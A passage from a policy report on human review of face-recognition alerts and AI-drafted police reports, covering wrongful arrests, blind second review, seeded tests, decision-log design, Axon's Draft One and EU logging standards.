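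Detroit has closed that gap with its own rules. In January 2020, its officers arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a false face recognition match and a line-up, and held him for about 30 hours. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new limits on police. They may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition match, or only on a match and a line-up that resulted from it. They also need independent evidence before holding such a line-up. The settlement requires training for officers and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

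Detroit's rule is better than Jacksonville Beach's because it expressly says that a line-up isn't corroboration, so an officer can't mistake it for that. It would have blocked Dillon's arrest, on the evidence that the ACLU describes, and Osorio's too. But it works only if someone outside the investigation knows that a face search took place. An affidavit that mentions only "investigative tools" would hide a breach of Detroit's rule, just as one hid a breach of Florence's.

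### When the check takes minutes

Police using live face recognition have a minute or two to judge each alert before the person is gone. London's Metropolitan Police began testing the technology in public in 2016. University of Essex researchers Fussey and Murray watched six of the later trials and published their results in 2019.

Of the 42 alerts that could be assessed, officers judged 26 credible and rejected 16. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one. If the 16 rejected alerts were all false, then, leaving out the four people who disappeared, officers approved 14 of 30 false alerts, or nearly half. That is much worse than the quarter approved by the volunteers in Maryland who saw a "same person" label.

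The technology has become much more accurate since then. By its own figures, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and had 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. That is about one false alert in 315,000 faces, compared with the one in 1,000 assumed for the railway station, so at this rate nearly everyone flagged is on the watchlist. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, but ten is too few to reliably measure a difference between groups. The software's low error rate is also little evidence of how officers treat the few people it gets wrong.

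Officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 after a false alert. He says they kept him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. They let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. Killinger's documents should have settled the matter too.

US immigration officers can use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph someone in the street and get back a name and immigration details within seconds. The same officer runs the search, judges the result and makes the arrest, so nobody else has to check the match. According to the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, immigration officials told his staff that a match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. If officers follow that advice, they will be repeating the Reno officer's mistake under official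 guidance.

The Department of Homeland Security says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold. But 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that the app gave two different names for a woman whom officers scanned twice during a raid in Oregon. At least one name was wrong. An officer who scanned her only once would not have seen the conflict.

A suspected gun leaves even less time to check an alert, and a false alert is more dangerous because officers arrive expecting a weapon. Sottile reports that in 2025 an AI security system at a Baltimore County high school flagged a student's empty Doritos bag as a possible firearm. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student.

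## Which review designs catch more errors?

In most of the arrests described above, someone looked at the match and approved it, so requiring human review is not enough. A better design lowers the share of false alerts that reviewers approve without making them reject many correct ones. Researchers have rarely tested such designs on working police officers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from studies of students and online volunteers, and the evidence for some popular measures is weaker than the reasoning behind them suggests.

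### Judging before seeing the answer

If the software's answer sways reviewers, one remedy is to make them decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient.

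Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before they accept an answer. These participants either made their own decision first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The first group chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, and the forcing group 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. Across all questions, including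 those where the AI was right, forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy, which implies that it also led people to reject some good advice.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Predicting violence is more like scoring bail risk than comparing faces. *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which forcing designs made automation bias worse.

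Showing the software's reasons is a common alternative. In five experiments that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a mole visible in both pictures might meet that condition, but a list of similarity measurements would not.

Deciding before seeing the software's answer takes perhaps a minute per case, and reviewers may resent it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The step becomes a formality if reviewers enter "unsure" every time and then copy the software. An agency can spot this by counting how often each reviewer's first answer is "unsure".

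In a face search, a reviewer cannot compare the faces before seeing the software's output, because the candidate list is that output. But she can judge the quality of the probe image and note any scars or moles before she opens the list, and she can compare the faces before she sees the software's scores.

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Stewart and Kukucka recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The reviewer never sees information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a candidate's criminal record. She records her own judgement before seeing relevant information that could sway her, such as the similarity score, and the system logs any change she then makes. They also suggest shuffling the candidates, showing them one at a time, and reminding the reviewer that the right person may not be on the list.

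The experiments described earlier show that scores, ranks and criminal records influence people. Professionals can be influenced too. In a study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. These findings are good evidence that such information sways judgement, but weaker evidence that hiding it would reduce wrongful arrests.

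Shuffling also discards useful information, because a good algorithm usually ranks the right face first if it is in the database. Without that ranking, a reviewer has to look at every face. At 30 seconds each, that takes 100 minutes for a list of 200 but four minutes for a list of eight, so shuffling makes sense only with short lists. It achieves nothing if the detective who ran the search tells the reviewer which candidate ranked first.

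### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

As in the earlier example of the EU's two-person rule, two reviewers who each approve 20% of false alerts would together pass only 4% if their mistakes were independent. But if the second reviewer knows the first one's answer and approves 80% of the false alerts the first approved, 16% pass (20% × 80%). The agency then pays for a second reviewer who catches only a fifth of the false alerts the first one missed.

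In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) argue that forensic laboratories should abandon checks by examiners who know the first examiner's answer, because such checks tend to reinforce errors and give a false impression of agreement. They add that researchers urgently need to test how well blind checks work.

The largest test comes from breast cancer screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and non-blind second readings of X-rays from 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if blind and 33.0% if not. The study was observational, so centres that used blind reading may have differed in other ways.

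Its figures also show that blind reviewers' errors are far from independent. In the blind group, first readers recalled 19,456 women, of whom 3,066 had cancer, leaving about 16,400 false recalls. Second readers rejected about 7,500 of the first readers' recalls. Even if none of those 7,500 women had cancer, the second readers repeated about 8,900 false recalls, or 54%. Blind second readers recalled fewer than 5% of women overall, so if their errors were independent, they would have repeated fewer than one false recall in 20. The errors overlap because some images mislead nearly everyone. If face reviewers repeated each other's errors 54% of the time, about 11% of false alerts would pass both reviewers, instead of the 4% expected with independent errors.

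Fingerprint research gives a better figure for the opposite mistake, wrongly ruling out a match. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a blind second examiner would contradict the first in 81% of such cases.

How the reviewers' answers are combined matters as much as whether the review is blind. The table assumes independent reviewers who each approve 20% of false alerts and 90% of correct ones.

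| Rule | False alerts approved | Correct alerts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 81% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 97% |
| Either of two may approve | 36% | 99% |

Some cancer screening programmes let either reader trigger a recall, because they most want to avoid missing a tumour. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in 99,013 screenings, adding a second reader's recalls raised cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 and false recalls from 24.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. When reviewers decide on an arrest, a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, so both reviewers should have to approve.

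A unit with time for three opinions can also average them. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018), students compared passport photographs with faces that real software had selected, and rated each pair from certain non-match to certain match. The score was roughly how often a true match got a higher rating than a false one. One student's ratings scored 0.873 and the average of three students' scored 0.941, which more than halves the mistakes. Averaging more than eight people added little.

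In practice, a second reviewer can easily learn the first reviewer's answer. According to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch programme found full blinding too complex, so its second readers only aimed not to look at the first opinion. A police unit could make a subtler mistake by sending the second reviewer only the alerts that the first one approved. In the station example, this would reduce her queue from 109 alerts to 29, but she would know the first answer every time. Mixing in 29 rejected alerts would hide the first answer, and she would still have only about half the work of a full second check.

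### Evidence from somewhere else

Corroboration can catch mistakes that every reviewer makes, because it doesn't depend on the candidate's face. This claim rests on that reasoning and the arrests described earlier, not on controlled experiments.

Corroboration helps more when fewer innocent people would fit it. If half the men in a town live near the shop, requiring that a candidate live near it removes only half of the false leads there. If one man in 100 would have sold the stolen drill's exact model online that week, requiring a record of such a sale removes 99%. A detective should also look for evidence that the candidate was elsewhere, since one reliable time card can outweigh several weak connections.

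Corroboration takes time and can intrude on privacy. Pulling bank and phone records for every face on a list would expose many innocent people to a search, so corroboration should come after the face comparison and start with what police already hold, such as whether the man was in jail that day. Requiring corroboration achieves little if a detective can count a line-up, his own look at the pictures, or another agency's copy of the same search result.

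### Reasons for saying yes

A review gate should require a sentence or two of reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that approving is not the easier choice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper mainly about supervising AI agents, proposes that every important decision record the condition under which it would have gone differently. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewer thought about a case before approving it.

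Unlike "The faces look alike", the statement "Both men have a notch in the left ear; I would reject the match if an earlier photograph showed none" meets that standard, because a second person can find the earlier photograph and check. Lumbroso also suggests testing a record by asking whether another reader can use it to predict what the decision-maker would do if the facts changed.

This method is supported by argument and examples but has not been tested. It takes only a minute or two per case. Reviewers can defeat it by pasting the same sentence into every file, but a supervisor can find this with a text search. Invented reasons are harder to spot, although a specific one gives a defence lawyer something to disprove.

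### Time, training and permission to refuse

The argument for a caseload limit is indirect. Hurried people rely more on software, and long lists reduce accuracy, so an agency that wants five minutes of attention per alert should give each reviewer no more than 12 an hour. If officers may act on alerts that nobody had time to review, errors in those alerts will go uncaught despite the limit. Unreviewed alerts should expire, and the agency should then hire more reviewers or raise the threshold so the software produces fewer alerts. A time minimum by itself is easy to evade, because a reviewer can decide in ten seconds and leave the file open.

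Training is the most popular measure, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. Stewart and Kukucka call its benefits for face comparison small and inconsistent. They also cite a US government report finding that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Experience alone doesn't prevent errors either. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day did no better than untrained students, and both groups made mistakes on about half the lists.

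Teaching people about bias has mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which trained mental health professionals made fewer errors on written cases, and another study in which training did not reduce medical students' errors. Choosing reviewers who score well on face tests helps modestly. In the experiment by Balsdon and colleagues, students who had done well on earlier tests were right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for everyone. Practice probably needs feedback to work, and few face reviewers learn which of their approvals were wrong.

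Giving reviewers the authority to refuse a decision addresses their fear of blame. An agency can reduce that fear by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for a reasoned refusal, and by having the reviewer report to someone outside the investigation. The Kentucky bail results suggest that protection from blame changes decisions, though those results concern judges.

A rejection should also stand unless new evidence appears. Suppose a detective can take a rejected match to another reviewer, and each reviewer independently approves 20% of false alerts. The chance that at least one of three reviewers approves a false alert is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Requiring new evidence will, however, keep some correct leads closed.

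### Testing the gate with known false alerts

An agency can adopt all these measures and its reviewers may still approve everything. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, write that there is no simple way to measure whether a person is mentally engaged in such a task. An agency can instead measure how many errors reviewers catch by using seeded tests, which mix known false alerts into the ordinary queue. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

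To make a seeded face alert, the agency photographs a volunteer, confirms that the database holds no picture of him, and then searches it for his face. Every candidate the search returns is wrong, and the faces are as similar as in a real error. The queue also needs known true matches, because otherwise a reviewer could pass the test by rejecting everything.

Suppose a reviewer approves none of 60 seeded false alerts. Her true approval rate may still be above zero, since she could have been lucky. If the rate is p, and each alert is a separate chance to err, the probability of no approvals in 60 is:

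(1 − p)⁶⁰

The chance of passing all 60 tests falls to 5% when the failure rate, p, is about 4.9%, so a reviewer with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in 20. The 4.9% figure is the 95% upper bound, which the rule of three approximates as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of tests with no failures. For 60 tests, that is 5%. To support the 2% rate in the station example, a reviewer would need to pass 150 tests without a failure, which would take about 12 hours at five minutes each. If she wrongly approves 3 of 60, the best estimate of her failure rate is 5%, but the upper bound is about 12%.

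Test results depend on how hard the cases are. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun, and none of the four matched. One bullet came from a plainly different type of gun, and only one examiner in 279 wrongly called it a match. For the other three, the false-match rate was 19%. A test with only easy bullets would have made the examiners look almost perfect. About half of the answers on the three harder bullets were "inconclusive", so a face unit should also report how often its reviewers decline to decide.

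Seeding a review queue with known false alerts can change the behaviour it measures. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are false and the agency adds 100 more as tests, false alerts rise from 1% of the queue to 10%. People notice errors better when errors are more common, so the tests may make reviewers more careful. That is a benefit, but the measured catch rate would no longer apply if the seeding stopped.

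The tests also raise ethical problems. Reviewers should know that some alerts are seeded, but not which ones, and a single failure should lead to feedback, not punishment. Reviewers who fear punishment will reject correct matches to protect themselves. Unlike the volunteer, the lookalikes in the database cannot consent, so the agency must keep test results out of their records. Software must also stop an approved test alert before it reaches an officer. Seeded alerts can delay real ones in a live operation, but an agency that tests only in quiet hours will miss the errors reviewers make when they are busy.

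Stewart and Kukucka describe a related method that adds photos of people known to be innocent, such as those who died before the crime, to real candidate lists. A reviewer who picks one of these photos has certainly made a mistake, and the detective learns this before acting.

### A gate for a face-search lead

Suppose a detective has a shop camera's picture of a man who stole power tools but doesn't know his name. A gate built from these measures could have five steps.

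| Step | Who acts | What they see | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture check | An analyst outside the investigation | Only the probe image | The image is too poor to compare |
| First comparison | A reviewer with good seeded-test results | The probe and up to eight shuffled faces, without names, scores or criminal records | She finds no match or can't decide |
| Second comparison | Another such reviewer | The same faces in a new order, without the first answer | She doesn't pick the same face |
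| Investigation | The detective | The name, the score and both reviewers' reasons | No independent link to the theft, or good evidence that the man was elsewhere |
| Approval | A supervisor from another unit | The whole file, including evidence against the match | She finds the link weak or a contradiction unexplained |

The reviewers see the scores after both have answered. A low score can prompt them to withdraw an approval, but a candidate whom either reviewer rejected stays rejected, even with a high score.

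The detective must then find evidence that connects this man to the theft and doesn't depend on his appearance, such as an online advert for a drill with the stolen one's serial number. A witness's choice from a line-up does not count. The detective must also ask where the man was, if he can do so without endangering anyone or losing evidence, and check the answer. In Robert Dillon's case, the supervisor would have been told how far he was from the restaurant and what the manager said about a regular customer. If the supervisor approves, the warrant application says that the name came from a face search.

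By a rough estimate, the detective's check of independent evidence matters more than a third look at the pictures. In 100 searches where the thief is not in the database, a first reviewer who makes mistakes about as often as the passport officers did would pick an innocent man in 50. If the second reviewer repeats 54% of those errors, 27 remain. If one innocent man in 20 would happen to fit the independent evidence, checking it leaves one or two errors. The one-in-20 rate is a guess.

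Urgent cases need a faster review. Peterson and colleagues list officers' reactions to a result, such as street stops, among the risks of face recognition. An alert about a man wanted for a recent stabbing can't wait for days of inquiries, but one reviewer can compare the pictures within a minute or two, before the dispatcher tells anyone to stop him. Officers may then approach, ask his name and look at his documents. They may detain him only if what they know and see gives them legal grounds, and a second reviewer should answer within, say, 15 minutes. If she says no or doesn't answer in time, they let him go unless they have found other grounds.

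When software reports a gun, as it did when it mistook a Doritos bag for one in Baltimore County, a person should check the video before armed officers leave. If the video is unclear, officers may still have to go, but the dispatcher should tell them that nobody has confirmed a weapon. The agency should count the urgent cases in which it sends officers without a full review, because if most alerts are handled this way, the review protects very few people.

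A reviewer's decision to cancel an alert only helps if officers hear about it, so each alert needs a number, an expiry time and a list of everyone who received it. When a reviewer cancels an alert, the dispatcher announces the cancellation by radio and each officer confirms hearing it. The dispatcher then calls by name any officer who hasn't confirmed. Officers also check the alert's status just before they stop someone, and an expired alert counts as cancelled, so a lost message doesn't leave a false alert active.

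Cancelling a warrant takes longer, because copies may have reached other agencies. The detective asks the court to withdraw it, has it removed from police databases, and tells every agency that received the search result. He also asks whether any jail is already holding the person and, if so, phones the jail and the prosecutor that day.

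## What should the logs record?

If the man arrested for the tool theft says that police have the wrong person, someone has to work out how his name came up and who agreed to act on it. That could be a defence lawyer, an auditor or an inspector from another force, and none of them was there at the time. They need to know:

- what went into the system and where it came from
- which system ran, in which version and with which settings
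- what came out
- what the reviewer saw
- what the reviewer did, and why
- what action followed, and how it turned out

An output log covers the input, the system and the output. The other answers have to come from the decision log.

The log should record the input picture and where it came from. If the entry for the Angela Lipps search had read "photograph on a suspected false licence", Fargo's detectives would have had reason to doubt that the face belonged to the woman at the bank counter. The log should also keep the unedited original so that an auditor can spot details added by sharpening software.

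Logs should record the system's settings, because a setting can decide an outcome by itself. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72, just below the 0.75 at which a person would review it. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs both numbers to ask whether the model scored it badly or the company chose the wrong threshold. The date of a face database matters too. If police added a thief's picture on Friday, a search two days earlier could not have found him.

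The logs should record the system's output as the whole candidate list. The detective's notes in Robert Dillon's case contain only one name and one score, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether another man scored nearly as high.

An engineer with the picture, the version, the settings and a copy of the database could rerun the search and get the same list. Solozobov points out that the ability to replay a decision is different from the ability to judge it. A replay does not show whether the reviewer had reason to refuse, or whether she saw a criminal record next to one of the faces. To show that, the log has to record what was on her screen, including the order of the faces, and her answer before and after she saw anything that might sway her.

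### A complete entry for one search

The entry below follows a fictional search through the five-step gate for face-search leads. Software can fill in the times, versions and scores, so people type only the source, their reasons, the evidence and the outcome.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Search 4417, by Detective Marsh, 4 March 2026, 09:10, to identify a man who stole power tools |
| Source of the probe image | Frame from the shop's till camera, 3 March, 17:12. The manager exported the file and confirmed that it shows the thief |
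| Edits | Analyst Osei cropped and brightened the frame at 09:25. The log holds both versions |
| Picture check | Osei, 09:31: good enough to compare, though a cap hides the hairline |
| System and settings | FaceFinder 5.2; up to eight candidates; threshold of 3.0 on the developer's scale |
| Database | County custody photographs, version of 4 March, 02:00; 1,204,331 pictures |
| Full candidate list | A 4.91, B 4.38, C 3.97, D 3.66, E 3.41, F 3.30, G 3.12, H 3.05, each with its record number |
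| First reviewer's screen | Lindqvist saw the probe and the faces in the order F, C, A, H, B, G, D, E, without names, scores or criminal records |
| First reviewer's viewing time | 10:05:10 to 10:12:40, with 2 min 50 s on B and at least 20 s on every other face |
| First reviewer's judgement | B. "Same gap in the left eyebrow. I would reject B if another photograph from this year showed no gap." |
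| Second reviewer | Adeyemi saw the faces in a new order, without Lindqvist's answer, from 10:40:05 to 10:46:20. She chose B because of the eyebrow and a mole on the neck |
| Changes after seeing the scores | None |
| Corroboration | 5 March: Marsh searched online adverts for the stolen serial numbers and found a drill for sale. The phone number in the advert belongs to B |
| Evidence against the match | B said he was at work. His time card shows that he left at 15:02, and the drive to the shop takes 40 minutes |
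| Approval | Inspector Kaur, from another unit, had authority to refuse, and the warrant form stayed locked until she answered. She read the file on 9 March from 11:00 to 11:35 and approved: "The advert links B to the drill, and the time card doesn't clear him." |
| Action | The warrant application of 9 March says that a face search returned B second out of eight. A judge signed the warrant on 10 March, and officers arrested B on 11 March |
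| Outcome | Officers found three of the stolen tools at B's home, and he pleaded guilty on 20 May. Police contacted none of the other seven candidates |

The software ranked the thief second, so a log that recorded just the top result would have contained the wrong man's name. If B were innocent, a lawyer could also use the entry to look for another photograph of B's eyebrow or ask whether someone else used his phone. If the developer later found that version 5.2 often confuses men in caps, the agency could find every search that used that version and had the same note about the picture.

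Viewing times are useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. A reviewer who spends three seconds on eight faces can't have compared them properly, but one who spends seven minutes may not have either. Solozobov accepts that, more generally, his framework can't determine from a log whether a person's review was real or ceremonial. An agency still needs seeded tests to find out.

A full entry for every search would be excessive. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail, and only the fullest includes every field. A police force could use a short entry when the software returns no candidates, and a full entry whenever a reviewer looks at a face.

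### Why rejected alerts belong in the log

The full form must also cover the faces that reviewers reject. Suppose two railway stations each scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted, and log only the alerts that their reviewers approve.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts from the software | 100 | 20 |
| False alerts the reviewer approved | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alerts the reviewer approved | 9 | 9 |
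| What a log of approvals contains | 29 approvals, 20 of them wrong | 29 approvals, 20 of them wrong |
| Share of false alerts approved | 20% | 100% |

Stations A and B have identical logs, which let an auditor calculate that 69% of the people detained at each station were not wanted. But Station A has a fairly careful reviewer and poor software, while Station B has software that makes a fifth as many mistakes and a reviewer who approves every alert. Because the logs omit rejected alerts, the auditor can't calculate the error rate of the reviewer or the software at either station, and so can't tell whether to fix the review or the software.

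The University of Essex researchers who watched the Metropolitan Police trials counted both the alerts that officers judged credible and the 16 they rejected. Without the count of rejections, nobody could have estimated what share of the false alerts officers approved.

An auditor also needs to know whether the rejections were right. She can ask an independent examiner to compare a random sample of the rejected faces again. She also needs the number of faces scanned to calculate how often the software flags innocent people, but a count is enough, so the station has no reason to keep pictures of 100,000 passengers.

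A file of rejected alerts lists people whom software wrongly flagged, so detectives should not be able to search it for suspects.

### When the output is text

The output log for a language model needs to be longer than the one for a face search because more things can change the output. Suppose a model drafts a report about a traffic stop, and the final version says the driver admitted drinking, but he denies having said so.

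| Field | What it might contain | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source recording and transcript | The driver says "yeah" while the officer is talking | The software took "I'm listening" for "I agree" |
| System instructions: standing text that the vendor or agency gives the model before every request | "Describe any signs of impairment" | A slant in every report |
| Prompt: the request for this report | "Traffic stop, suspected drink-driving" | The officer suggested the conclusion |
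| Retrieved documents: files that the software adds to the request | The driver's arrest record from 2021 | A fact from an old case entered the new one |
| Tool calls: requests the model sends to other software, and the replies | A number-plate lookup | The lookup returned another driver's details |
| Model version and settings | The model's exact name and date, and how much randomness it uses | An update changed how the model writes |
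| Raw output | "The driver admitted he had been drinking" | The model introduced the error |
| Human edits, with times | The officer changed "a drink" to "several drinks" | The officer introduced the error |

If the agency keeps only the final report, the driver's lawyer can't tell these explanations apart.

It may seem unnecessary to store the raw output if the agency has the prompt and can simply run the model again. But a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it gives every possible continuation a probability, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose a draft has 20 places where two wordings are equally likely, and the choices are independent. The chance that a second run makes all 20 choices the same way is:

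(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

Most of the differences would be harmless, but one could be between "raised his hand" and "raised his fist". An engineer can turn the randomness off so the software always picks the likeliest word, although tiny rounding differences between computers can still change the result when two words are almost equally likely. Vendors also retire models, so the model that wrote a report may no longer be available when the case comes to trial. A new run would then show what a different model writes.

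Nobody should treat a model's explanation of why it wrote something as evidence of how it reached its answer. The model produces the explanation in the same way as the report, by predicting plausible text, and it has no record of its calculations to consult. If the explanation for calling the driver "agitated" is that he shouted, an engineer can test it by deleting the shouting from the transcript and running the same model many times. If "agitated" appears just as often as before, the explanation was probably wrong. The log should keep such explanations and label them as model output.

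The agency may not be able to fill in all these fields alone. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with an Italian bank on hiring software built on another company's language model. The researchers found that a company in this position may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A police force that buys report-writing software is a step further from the model's developer, so before signing the contract it should ask for the exact model version, the system instructions and notice of every update.

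### Axon's Draft One

Draft One is a report-writing tool from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. It uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft a narrative from a camera's audio, but not its video. The officer fills in or deletes the gaps the software marked in brackets, corrects the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies the narrative into the police report.

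In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. EFF (2025) found that the software's draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window, so nothing showed whether the software or the officer had written a given sentence. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

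Draft One's audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. An auditor could see that someone had used Draft One on a certain night, but not what it wrote. She also couldn't export a list of every report written with it, so she might have to check officers one at a time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list these reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it put a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One". Axon had been tracking which reports used the tool, and exported the data when police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request.

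Another Axon employee defended the missing drafts by saying that an officer with a word processor doesn't have to save every version. EFF replies that a Draft One report has two sources, the company's software and the officer, and should count as two records. EFF's argument is better because the software writes the first draft and the officer is supposed to correct it as a safeguard. Only a comparison of the two texts can show whether the officer did. EFF opposes any police use of AI to write reports, but its account of the missing drafts is based on Axon's manuals and statements.

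A police force that kept the drafts could count how many its officers sign unchanged. Supervisors could use that count to decide where to check for rubber-stamping, though it wouldn't be proof, since some drafts may need no changes. They have some reason to check, because Axon told the Frederick police that a bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass its safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

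Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that agencies can now keep first drafts.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The bill created *Penal Code section 13663*, under which a police report written with AI must name the program and disclose its use, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio footage went into it. Utah's law, as EFF describes it, requires only a disclaimer and an officer's confirmation of accuracy.

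California's rule would settle many disputes like the driver's, because if "admitted he had been drinking" is in the first draft, the software wrote it. But the law defines the first draft as the initial text that the AI produces. If an officer generates three drafts and uses the third, the agency can comply by keeping only the first. Anyone who compares that draft with the final report will then blame the officer for changes that the software made. An early version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft (California Legislature, 2025). Amendments also narrowed the audit trail, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

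The law doesn't mention the prompt, the system instructions or the model version, and it may not cover everything the officer tells the software. Axon (2025) announced in March that officers could narrate an incident from their browser afterwards, and Draft One would add their words to the camera transcript or write a report from the narration alone. Axon said it didn't save the narration as evidence, although a note of it went into the audit trail. If the officer said "he seemed drunk" and the software wrote it up, the first draft would make the officer's claim look like the software's. It's unclear whether browser narration counts as "audio footage" under the California law.

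### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the agency monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association, lists four minimum fields:

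- the start and end time of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the results

An agency could meet this minimum for search 4417 by logging its start and end times, the name of the custody database, the picture of the thief, and the names of the reviewers, Lindqvist and Adeyemi. These four fields leave out the threshold, the scores, the other candidates, and the reviewers' answers and reasons, so they would not show whether the reviewers had approved the match. The general duty to record events that indicate risk may require more, but it doesn't specify what. These duties apply from December 2027, with the longer transition for existing systems described earlier.

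Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive already requires European police to keep a log whenever someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received it. Such logs are a good way to catch an officer who looks up his neighbour. They would also help an agency withdraw a false match, because they show which other forces received the name. But Article 25 concerns access to data, so a log that satisfies it can show that a reviewer opened a man's record at 10:05 without showing whether she thought the match was correct.

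### The logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it and ties it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither was final in June 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, now titles the international standard ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists its European version as a final draft. The European standards committee's draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has been out for comment since May 2026, and its publication is planned for May 2027. If the EU then cites that standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

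The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists what a log entry can contain: a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a level of importance. Its example event types include a user overriding the system. It names normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as the three triggers for logging. The provider has to explain and justify how it chose which events to log, and state what the system does if the log runs out of memory. The draft also notes that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use, so an agency has good reason to revise its log fields after the first few complaints.

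The draft leaves most choices to the provider. It sets no fixed format, and which events to log depends on the risk. According to VDE's summary, logs must mostly capture error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. Engineers need these to repair software, but a face search that returns an innocent man who looks like the thief produces no error code, because the software has worked normally.

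The European draft has a clause for each of the AI Act's four biometric fields. It defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a second reviewer's failure to answer could count as one. But it explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A face search can pass that check and still lead to the arrest of the wrong man. His lawyer wants to know why police acted on the result, and neither standard is designed mainly to show that.

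### When a log can't support a finding

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy a duty to record events and still be useless for establishing the facts that matter in law. He considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as "Was a human able to intervene?" A basic log may show that the software produced an alert at 14:30, a reviewer clicked "approve" at 14:31 and officers made an arrest at 14:40. It doesn't show whether the reviewer had the power to refuse, or whether the officers had already set off when she clicked.

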